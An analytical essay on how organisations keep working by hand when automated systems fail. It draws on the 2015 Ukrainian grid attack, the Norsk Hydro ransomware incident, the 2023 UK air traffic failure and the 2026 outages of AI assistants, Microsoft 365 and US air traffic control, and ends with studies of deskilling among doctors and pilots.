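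*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, stresses that the attackers cut the power themselves using the companies' own control software, not malware. The report counts at least 27 substations offline and says this number is probably too low. It must be, because the report also lists 30 at one company, Kyivoblenergo. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert based on a US government team's interviews in Ukraine, puts the total at more than 50. In 2021 ICS-CERT updated the public version of the alert to say that the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

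The attackers also tried to stop the companies from restoring power. They corrupted the converters that carried commands from the control room to the substations, and not even the manufacturer could repair them. They wiped computers, set backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. At one company they disabled the internal telephone server, which cut the head office off from its regional offices and substations.

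Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The most exact times are for Kyivoblenergo, which lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers, starting at about 3:35 p.m., and had reconnected everyone by 6:56 p.m. That is an average of one substation every seven minutes, which would have required several crews working at once.

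Electricity distribution suits manual fallback. Once someone closes a breaker, the substation supplies its customers without further work. The network stays as it was until something changes it, so the SCADA software can fail without causing an outage. Each Ukrainian substation therefore needed only one visit to restore supply, whereas nurses working on paper have to repeat the manual work for every dose. The outage also left no backlog, because utilities didn't have to deliver the missed electricity later.

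Remote control took far longer to return than the power did. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) found that the companies were still operating their substations manually more than two months later. ICS-CERT's update of 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, described all three as running under "constrained operations". They were supplying everyone but were less able to notice and deal with new problems, and any fault or routine switching job could mean sending staff back out to a substation.

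### What made the Ukrainian recovery possible

The substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, according to E&E News. The crews also knew how to use them. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for an attack on their control systems but recovered quickly because they had experience with manual operation.

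Of the five requirements for a manual mode, the Ukrainians had skilled people, hand-operated equipment and enough staff for the area they served. The crews probably knew much of the information they needed from memory. They lacked a written plan for this kind of attack, but practice seems to have made up for it. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the mostly rural areas served by two of the companies were used to power cuts. If so, those companies' crews had probably had plenty of practice at restoring power.

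Conditions were also favorable. Hospitals and important government buildings had generators, and the temperature that day was above 10°C in much of the country, unusually mild for December. A six-hour outage in a hard frost would have been more dangerous, even if the crews had worked just as fast.

A second attack, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, cut off a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission company. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (Slowik, 2018) reports that Ukrenergo also switched to manual mode and began restoring power in 30 minutes. Restoring one substation is much easier than restoring 50, but the quick start suggests that the 2015 recovery was not a fluke.

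### Whether a more automated grid could do the same

ICS-CERT warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation than Ukraine's did. SANS thought power companies with more automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues argued for putting people and non-programmable controls back into the most important parts of the grid. One of them recalled "Fred", a worker who slept at the substation and changed settings when someone told him to.

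Automation does not by itself remove the manual fallback. The Ukrainian companies had automated enough for an attacker to open their breakers remotely, but they still had manual controls and crews who could reach them.

Marty Edwards, then the director of ICS-CERT, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company whose staff are in one small region than for one spread across several states. Suppose a company has 30 crews and each substation visit takes 45 minutes, including the drive. The crews could visit 60 substations in an hour and a half, but 600 would take 15 hours. On a larger grid the drives would also be longer, and crews might have to close some breakers in a particular order.

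Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the large US utility Southern Company, was more confident. He said the industry could run manually because "We used to do it." This is weak evidence that it still can, because the people who ran it manually retire, as they had at Colonial.

Cris Thomas, a strategist at a network security company, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of better cyberdefences "a step backward". He had a point about money, since the two compete for the same budget. But patches and secure code make a successful attack less likely, while manual controls shorten the outage if one succeeds. The Ukrainian companies would have benefited from better passwords, but they would still have needed their trucks to restore power. In the US, *Senate Passes King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyber Attacks*, from Senator King's office, cites Ukraine's manual technology as part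 of the inspiration for a law to study such controls.

None of this evidence measures what an American utility could do by hand. The warnings are plausible judgements by people who know the equipment, but the Ukrainian case shows only that a moderately automated grid could be run manually.

### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware encrypted files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, which employed about 35,000 people in 40 countries. The attackers had entered the network three months earlier through an infected attachment in a genuine email conversation with a customer. Hydro shut down its network, isolated its plants and told staff there to work manually. Nobody could use a printer, so the first warning at the head office entrance was handwritten.

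Norsk Hydro's managers decided that morning not to pay the ransom. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) quotes the reasoning of Torstein Gimnes Are, the company's head of information security. Payment might bring back the data, but Hydro would still have to rebuild its servers, PCs and networks to be sure the attackers were gone. Hydro also had backups separate from its main IT platform. Being able to keep producing must have made it easier to refuse. Colonial had far less manual capacity and paid its attackers.

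Hydro published its output during the outage, which few companies do. The figures below come from its *Update on cyber attack March 22* and *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019).

| Business area | 22 March | 28 March |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Normal | Normal |
| Bauxite & Alumina | Normal | Normal |
| Primary Metal | Normal, with more manual work | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled Products | Normal, with more manual work | Normal, with more manual work |
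| Extruded Solutions | About 50% | 80–85% in three units, 40–50% in the fourth |

The fourth unit, Building Systems, was at only about 20% on 27 March, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. The unit more than doubled its output in a day.

The 22 March figure is the best measure of what Extruded Solutions could do without its IT, because the company had only had three days to restore anything. Later figures reflect repairs as well as manual work. "Normal" may slightly overstate production in the other areas, since Hydro later described it as "close to normal" and dependent on labour-intensive workarounds. Even so, half of normal output in the worst-hit area is several times what Colonial managed.

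That 50% was an average across plants. Some switched their machines to manual control and kept going, but in many cases production lines had to stop, according to the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m*.

### Why some Hydro plants managed better than others

Hydro's power stations escaped the attack because Norwegian preparedness rules required their systems to be separate from the company's IT platform. Most factories could also keep running at first, since the platform did not control their machines directly. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, based on interviews with Are and the company's communications chief, Halvor Molland, reports that the factories soon ran into trouble because they had no customer lists or order books.

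This helps to explain the gap between the business areas. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can carry on for some time without knowing who will buy it. Extruded Solutions presses aluminium through shaped dies to make products to order, so its workers needed to know which shape, alloy and length each customer wanted. Hydro's finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, said in BusinessLive's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019) that the critical issue was finding specific orders and the recipes for fulfilling them. Building Systems, which supplies parts for windows, doors and façades, probably needed even more detail for each order, though Hydro did not give a reason for its slower recovery.

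The sales manager at the plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, distrusted the IT system, so every Monday morning he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder. According to Molland, the factory could operate as normal, and the sales manager "became a hero". Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for customer data that someone might have printed and thrown away.

The plant was also lucky that the attack came early on a Tuesday, when the binder was less than a day old. On a Friday it would have lacked most of a week's new orders, and after a month it would have been of little use. Molland gave no production figures for Lichtervelde, and as communications chief he had reason to tell a good story. But his account is consistent with Kallevik's, and a weekly printout costs very little.

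Other plants were short of the skills and equipment needed for manual operation. Molland said Hydro had automated some factories too much and removed "a few too many buttons". Some machines had run automatically for so long that nobody in the workforce had ever operated them by hand. Retired employees came back and offered to help with the machines and the old paper system.

Bainbridge had foreseen this loss of skill between generations. Hydro's former manual operators had already left, and the company depended on them being alive, nearby and willing to help. Norwegian newspapers ran headlines saying pensioners had saved Hydro. Molland would not go that far, and nobody seems to have published how many retirees helped or how much output they made possible. The retirees cannot account for the normal output at Lichtervelde, where the binder was enough. Hydro concluded that it made sense to put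 some manual controls back on its machines.

Hydro was strongest in planning. It had emergency organisations at company, business-area and plant level, and it had practised for a cyberattack, though not for one this large. Executives photographed handwritten warnings and texted them to managers around the world, who had them copied at local print shops. By 22 March, Hydro had received no reports of safety incidents from the attack, even though it had just changed how it ran heavy machinery. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues judged in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that manual operation and offline documents had been critical in limiting the damage.

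### How long Hydro worked by hand and what it cost

Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 5* (2019), published 17 days after the attack, reported that most operations were at or near normal output, though invoicing, billing and reporting were still delayed. Molland said that most of the group had to work for six to eight weeks as if it had no computers. Three months after the attack, the BBC reported that full recovery was still many months away.

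Hydro's production recovered well before its IT did. For weeks in between, the company made nearly its usual amount of aluminium, but with far more human effort. A company can therefore have a fallback capacity close to 100% but be unable to sustain it for long.

In its *Update on cyber attack March 26*, Hydro estimated that the first full week cost NOK 300–350 million, mostly from lost margins and volumes in Extruded Solutions. Hydro estimated the total cost at about NOK 800 million, or roughly $90 million. About two-fifths of the cost therefore came from the first week, when the plants were producing least. Briggs gives a lower total of about $71 million, which may come from an earlier estimate.

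### UK air traffic control, August 2023

On the public holiday of 28 August 2023, NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, lost the ability to process flight plans automatically. A flight plan lists the points an aircraft will pass on its route. Airlines file their plans with a European centre, and NATS's software converts them into the form that British controllers use.

One flight plan contained two points with the same name, thousands of miles apart and both outside the UK. The software could not identify which part of the route crossed British airspace, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong information. In another common-mode failure, the backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down too.

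Staff began entering flight plans by hand. The reported rates are about 60 an hour manually and about 400 an hour automatically, which would put manual capacity at 15% of the automatic rate. Staff could have handled a somewhat larger share of incoming plans if 400 was the software's maximum rather than the number that arrived each hour.

The manual mode was safe because NATS reduced traffic to a level controllers could handle manually. Controllers still had radar and radio, and could guide aircraft already in the air. NATS accepted only those new flights for which it had reliable information, and the rest waited on the ground. An airline can safely hold an aircraft at the gate, but passengers miss connections and crews run out of legal working hours, as they did at Delta.

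NATS also had a buffer. The controllers' system stored about four hours of flight data, so a quick repair might have spared passengers most of the disruption. The backlog formula can include such a buffer, *b*, if the stored data lasts for its full length:

**(1 − *m*)(*T* − *b*) / *s***

After a six-hour outage with a four-hour buffer, manual capacity of 0.15 and spare capacity of 0.1, the backlog would take 0.85 × 2 / 0.1 = 17 hours to clear. That is longer than most airports' working day, and many flights would have to be cancelled rather than flown late. Doubling the manual rate would cut the recovery time to 14 hours, while repairing the software one hour sooner instead would cut it to 8.5.

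The repair was slow, and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, had to restrict traffic before the stored data ran out. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, found that an engineer had to travel to the site to restart the system because he could not do it from home. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places at the end of a busy holiday weekend, and some passengers waited days for another flight.

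NATS had people who could enter flight plans manually, the equipment, access to the plans and a procedure for limiting traffic, but it had far too few people for the volume. Matching the automatic rate would have taken almost seven times as many, and keeping them on duty would have been expensive. For a task like this, a backup that runs different software, or a program that sets aside a plan it cannot read and continues with the next, would probably protect passengers better than a larger manual team.

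## The outages of 2026: AI assistants, Microsoft 365 and US air traffic

On 3 September 2026, the widely used AI assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at overlapping times, and all were working again within four hours. On 12 November, a fault in Microsoft 365 cut most users off from their email, some of them for nearly a day. The next day, unstable radio and radar signals led the US government to halt departures nationwide for four to five hours. People could put off much of the affected office work until the systems returned, so these outages are better evidence of how backups fail together than of how well people work by hand.

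### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September

Press accounts differ on how long these outages lasted, partly because some count until the repair and others until the company closed its incident entry. The times below are in US Eastern time and come from the companies' updates. The monitoring service Pulsetic copied Anthropic's updates in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and OpenAI's in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) gives the length of Grok's outage from SpaceXAI's record, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists the stated causes.

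| Service | Company | Affected | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 9:26 a.m. to 12:16 p.m. | Infrastructure problem |
| Grok | SpaceXAI | 9:30 a.m. to 1:07 p.m. | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | OpenAI | 10:43 to 11:17 a.m., with further errors later | Routing error |

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported "elevated errors", which means that more requests than usual failed, but not necessarily all of them.

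Ticong calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from 10:43 a.m. to 12:16 p.m., assuming ChatGPT had problems throughout. OpenAI said it fixed the routing error after 34 minutes. If that had ended the problems for all users, the overlap would also have been 34 minutes. But OpenAI kept its incident entry open until 12:55 p.m., and Xinhua reports a second period of errors, so some users probably lost access for much longer.

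The companies have not identified a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to other companies that used its computers but did not name them. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, so a shared computing centre could plausibly explain both failures. ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and its routing error does not suggest the same cause. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, the three largest cloud companies reported no downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

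The outages may also have coincided by chance. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages of single assistants are common but that simultaneous outages of all three are unusual.

### Why a second supplier did not help

Many businesses keep a second AI supplier as a fallback. How much this helps depends on whether the two suppliers fail independently. Let *p* be the share of the time that each supplier is down, and *c* the share when a common fault takes down both. A customer then has neither supplier for roughly this share of the time:

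**c + (p − c)²**

Suppose a customer has two suppliers, each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a common fault causes a tenth of each supplier's downtime, that rises to about nine and a half hours. Adding a third supplier exposed to the same fault would reduce it by only about 40 minutes.

Suppliers that share no equipment can still affect each other when customers switch between them. If three suppliers have equal numbers of users and one fails, the other two must each handle 50% more requests to replace it. If two fail, the third must handle three times its normal load. No company blamed extra demand for the outages on 3 September. But users of Google's Gemini also reported problems, although Google acknowledged no incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service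 Outages*. People switching from the other services could explain some of those reports.

Switching also takes preparation. Many companies reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. Ticong points out that software tied to one supplier's API cannot switch automatically unless engineers have set up that option in advance. A second supplier is what Shelby would call a fictional fallback unless the company has an account with it, permission to send it the same data, and instructions that work with its model.

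Tools that send many requests are more exposed to failed requests than a person typing into a chat window. If a coding agent needs 50 successful requests to finish a task and 5% of requests fail at random, it finishes only about 8% of its tasks without retries. Retrying each failed request once raises that to about 88%. Retries help less in a real outage because a request that has just failed is likely to fail again. They also add to the load on the servers.

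A code editor such as Cursor, which offers models from several companies, makes switching easier by letting a programmer choose another model from a menu, but this doesn't help if the alternatives are down too. The programmer can still write code by hand in the same editor, but may no longer have the skill or the time to do so.

Duke IT's log *AI* (2026) shows how the outage affected a university with more than one AI supplier. At 11:11 a.m. Duke University confirmed a problem with OpenAI's services, which also affected its own DukeGPT. Eighteen minutes later it reported trouble with Claude too. Claude was working again by 12:34 p.m., while OpenAI's services were still recovering, so Duke's second supplier became useful only towards the end of the outage. The log records when services failed and returned, but not what students and staff did in the meantime.

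Claude customers whose software could switch between Anthropic's models might have resumed work sooner than those who waited for OpenAI. Anthropic published what it called an exhaustive list of affected models, which did not include its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. By 11:25 a.m., only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems.

### Counting AI outages

The September outage followed several others in 2026. The table uses incident write-ups by OpenAI (2026), Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) and, for 3 March, IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

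| Date | Company | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Anthropic | 7.5 hours, on and off | Errors returned after the first fixes |
| 4 March | OpenAI | 30 minutes | A large batch of queued infrastructure jobs ran at once |
| 6 May | Anthropic | 1 hour 22 minutes | Errors affected all the main Claude products |
| 2 June | OpenAI | 2 hours 15 minutes | Codex wrongly rejected requests; some ChatGPT logins failed |
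| 19 July | OpenAI | 57 minutes | Cloud maintenance reduced capacity in one region |
| 23 July | OpenAI | 6 hours 42 minutes | Network maintenance failed at an infrastructure supplier |

On 23 July, services began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic protection against cyberattacks then disrupted the network again. Users who returned to ChatGPT at the first sign of recovery could have lost access a second time.

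Ookla, which runs the problem-reporting site Downdetector, counted high-disruption days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counts as high-disruption for a service when users file more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The total counts each service separately, so one calendar day can count more than once.

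Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. The three services other than Claude had 12 days in total, at least double their total a year earlier. Claude's figure is harder to interpret because its use was growing fast, and its average daily reports tripled between February and March 2026. If a service gains enough users, an ordinary day can produce ten times as many reports as the service's earlier daily median, even if its reliability hasn't changed. This probably inflated Claude's count, although the outage of 3 March was real.

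User reports are good at showing when a sudden failure began and whether many people noticed it, but they are a poor measure of its size because the counts depend heavily on which website people use to complain. For ChatGPT on 3 September, *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) gave more than 35,000 reports from the United States, while Pulsetic recorded a peak of 11 an hour. Pulsetic's peak for Claude was 185 an hour, which would make Claude's outage look about 17 times as large as ChatGPT's.

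Reports also leave out automated work that fails while nobody is watching, and a student who waited five minutes counts the same as a company that lost a day's output. Measuring fallback capacity would require records of work completed before and during the outage, such as invoices sent or support requests answered.

### Microsoft 365 on 12 November

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the email outage to a hidden Windows defect on its gateway servers, which handle users' connections to Exchange Online, the service that holds their mailboxes. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, while fixing something else. It caused no outage until 12 November, when three conditions combined to put the servers under heavy load:

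- Planned maintenance had reduced gateway capacity by 14%.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, had moved to the same gateways.
- North American use was at its daily peak.

With 14% of capacity missing, each remaining server has about 16% more work. The defect made overloaded servers stop responding, and Microsoft's system automatically redistributed their traffic to other servers. This normally protects users, but here it overloaded those servers too. The load on the remaining gateways doubles if half fail and is five times as high if 80% fail. More than 80% of the affected gateways stopped responding. Endicott (2026) adds in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system meant to contain such failures also failed.

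Testing had missed the danger partly because the newer servers in use were more vulnerable than those in Microsoft's laboratories, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. This was another common-mode failure, because every gateway with the defect could fail in the same way. Adding more gateways of the same kind would have raised the load needed to trigger the failure but would not have removed the fault.

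*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that some organisations were down for just under a day; others therefore recovered sooner. *Did AI break the internet this month?* (Hardy, 2026) cites reports of problems in at least 74 countries and territories.

An office that bought most of its software from Microsoft could lose several ways of working around the outage at once. The affected services included Teams, the file stores SharePoint and OneDrive, the AI assistant Copilot, and Universal Print, which some offices use to reach their printers. In September, Duke had directed people with questions about the AI outage to a Teams site. Ten weeks later, an outage that affected Teams could have made such a site unavailable.

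Staff could still telephone, use private email or, like the traders Butcher interviewed, go back to fax. However, a message from an unfamiliar address may be fraudulent, and iTnews reported that phishers quickly exploited the outage. Microsoft cannot tell from failed connections to its servers how many decisions its customers made by telephone.

Email recovers from an outage more easily than most services. The sender's server normally keeps trying to deliver a message for some time, so much of the backlog clears without human help. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) initially told readers that no email was lost, but advised them to check that anything important had arrived. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reported that, according to Microsoft's final account, some messages never reached their recipients.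 Someone had to notice the failure and send those messages again.

### The halt to US departures on 13 November

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, says its technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Its *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order to halt departures as a precaution. Stoddard (2026) reports in *Nationwide ground stop lifted, but delays will linger* that the halt lasted more than four hours, while CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) gives about five. The halt was the second nationwide one since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

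The contractor L3Harris had been replacing the FAA's old copper lines with optical fibre. AP's *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026) reports that after L3Harris installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, radio and radar signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The FAA said excess data was flooding the network, with 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Modern equipment can usually handle 200 to 250 attempts a second, so the damage probably depended on how the rest of the network responded.

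The manufacturer said its routers had worked properly. This does not necessarily contradict the FAA, since a working router can still cause problems if technicians configure it badly or connect it to incompatible equipment. The FAA had not determined the root cause by 17 November, according to ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026).

A router failure at the FAA on 19 November 2009 had a milder effect. The system for loading flight plans stopped, and staff entered the plans by hand. AIN's *ATC System Failure Causes Delays* (2009) describes delays of up to 90 minutes and some cancellations, but aircraft kept departing. British staff also entered flight plans by hand in 2023, while controllers still had radar and radio.

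In 2026 the fault affected the equipment that controllers need to work without automation. They can keep aircraft apart without radar by asking pilots for their positions and leaving larger gaps, but only if the radio is dependable. Halting departures limited how many aircraft controllers had to manage over unreliable links, and was easy because most of the affected aircraft were still on the ground.

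Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and were still recovering the next day. If no flights leave for four and a half hours and an airline then has 20% spare capacity, the backlog formula gives 22.5 hours of flying to catch up, ignoring cancellations. The FAA's halt was much shorter than Microsoft's outage, but it left aircraft and crews in the wrong places, whereas most delayed emails needed no further attention.

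The FAA stopped installing the new routers and disabled the other 68 already in place, according to *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* (Moon, 2026). One of them, in Amarillo, Texas, had also malfunctioned. Disabling so many at once was probably possible because older connections could still carry the traffic. If contractors remove the copper lines when the fibre is complete, the FAA will no longer be able to roll back this way.

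### Whether AI-written code contributed

Because these failures came so close together, some commentators asked whether AI was responsible. Goldstein (2026), a cybersecurity professor and former Pentagon official, argues in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that AI contributed indirectly. He says companies have rewarded their technology teams for adopting AI and working fast, and have neglected stability. He cites a KPMG survey in which 62% of US technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security.

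Goldstein describes a second way AI could cause outages. AI tools now find many security flaws, and Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November. As a chief information officer, he used to let other organisations try a patch first, but attackers now exploit flaws too quickly for that. More patches and less time to test them would cause more failures even if people wrote every patch.

This concern is reasonable, but it does not show that AI caused the November outages. Goldstein lists the causes the organisations gave: a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. None of the organisations attributed its outage to AI-written code. His survey figures describe companies in general and do not show how Microsoft wrote its July fix or how L3Harris configured its router.

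The 2009 failure happened long before AI models wrote production software. eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* reports that Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, installed a replacement router with a configuration error that blocked three-quarters of the network's routes. Routine maintenance can therefore cause such an outage without AI, but this does not rule out a role for AI in 2026.

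Settling the question would require the change records for the faulty software and router settings, including who or what wrote each change and who approved it. The number of changes matters as well as the quality of AI-written code. If AI lets a company make twice as many changes and the same share is faulty, the company will have twice as many faults to catch. It would need to halve the error rate or test more to avoid letting more faults through.

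### What a few hours without AI can show

A short outage can test whether a second supplier's account works, whether software switches over automatically and whether staff know where to find news of the failure, since each of these succeeds or fails within the first hour. A short outage is a much weaker test of manual capacity, because people can postpone the tasks for which they would normally use AI. A programmer might attend meetings or review a colleague's work for three hours, then write the code in the afternoon.

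The effect is also too small to show up in most output records. A three-hour outage takes up 7.5% of a 40-hour week. If a team does nothing during the outage and makes up half the lost work by Friday, its weekly output falls by less than 4%, which could easily be normal variation. Its record would look almost the same as that of a team that worked well by hand throughout.

In a two-week outage, deadlines would arrive, staff would run out of other tasks, and managers would learn whether they had enough people for the full volume of work and whether those people still had the necessary skills. At Norsk Hydro, factories ran normally at first but later struggled because they lacked customer lists, a problem that an outage of a few hours might never have revealed.

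Companies can test their fallbacks before such an outage. Ticong suggests removing the main AI model from a task and checking that employees can finish it with the substitute, without asking for new access or rebuilding their instructions. To measure manual capacity, a company could have one team work without any AI model for a fortnight, under its usual deadlines, and compare its work with that of a similar team that kept its tools.

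## Whether people who work with AI lose the ability to work without it

In several experiments, people who let AI do a task for them learned less than people who did more of it themselves. There is less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have. A 2025 study of Polish doctors found a decline, but a 2026 Norwegian trial found none. All these studies test individuals, while an organisation's fallback capacity also depends on how many people it still employs.

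An organisation can lose its manual ability because experienced workers get rusty, because new workers never learn the task unaided, or because people who can do it leave. A simple formula combines the three. Let *n* be the number of staff as a share of the number needed to do all the work by hand, and *h* the share of those staff who joined after AI arrived. Let *v* be what a veteran can do without AI and *b* what a newer worker can do, each as a share of a fully practised person's output. Manual capacity is then

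***m* = *n* × [(1 − *h*)*v* + *hb*]**

Suppose a firm has 80% of the staff it would need to do all its work without AI. Without AI, veterans work at 90% of full output and newer workers at 50%. If a quarter of the staff are newer, the firm can do 64% of its work without AI. If three-quarters are newer, it can do only 48%, even though the headcount is the same and no one has forgotten anything.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

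In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

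The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the system and were less motivated and focused without it. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, but the doctors knew when the system was off, and their rate still did not return to its earlier level. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in health care, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at such tasks.

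The patients may also have changed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds of detecting an adenoma 31% lower. They could not fully adjust for the reason for each examination, because it was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

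Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised a different objection in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). He argued that a heavier workload might explain the drop, since the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. However, Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. If these examinations replaced screening ones, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the count suggests. The study has no record of how long doctors spent looking, so it cannot show whether they hurried.

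The results with AI switched on make the drop harder to interpret. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, still below their rate before AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Relying on the system may have made the doctors less careful whether or not it was on, but a change in the patients would also have lowered both rates.

If the detection system had failed, these centres could still have examined every patient. Without AI they found adenomas at 89% of the rate with it, a difference of about three patients in every hundred. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after the centres adopted AI. So even if the decline was real, these centres had a strong fallback for this one task.

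### The Norwegian trial

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then reported a contrary result. Yuichi Mori worked on both that study and the Polish one.

In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

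| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. An outage is more like the Polish situation, because staff use the system until it fails. The Norwegian doctors could also have had a short dip that the averages don't show, since most of the experienced ones performed more than 100 examinations in the final phase and may have recovered after the first few.

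The experienced Norwegian doctors were also a weak test of reliance on AI. AI did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced group, the 95% range includes a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

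Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the technology arrived. But doctors normally improve over three years, which could have hidden a loss. A temporary drop like the one in Poland therefore remains possible, but the evidence does not show how common or large it is.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

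Aviation researchers were studying the decline of unused skills long before doctors had AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had trained extensively in flying by hand, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which tells a pilot how to steer) switched off.

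The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact. When they flew the descent towards the airport by hand, they strayed from their assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot. With so few pilots, this difference could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. The flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. Without it, only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation tasks without a significant error. Four failed to set the course for the final approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They still knew how to operate the older radio equipment, so their trouble was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

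The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument faults. When an altimeter began to lag, every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but the five who did not check it against the other altimeters drifted from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Their practice may have covered only a few familiar faults.

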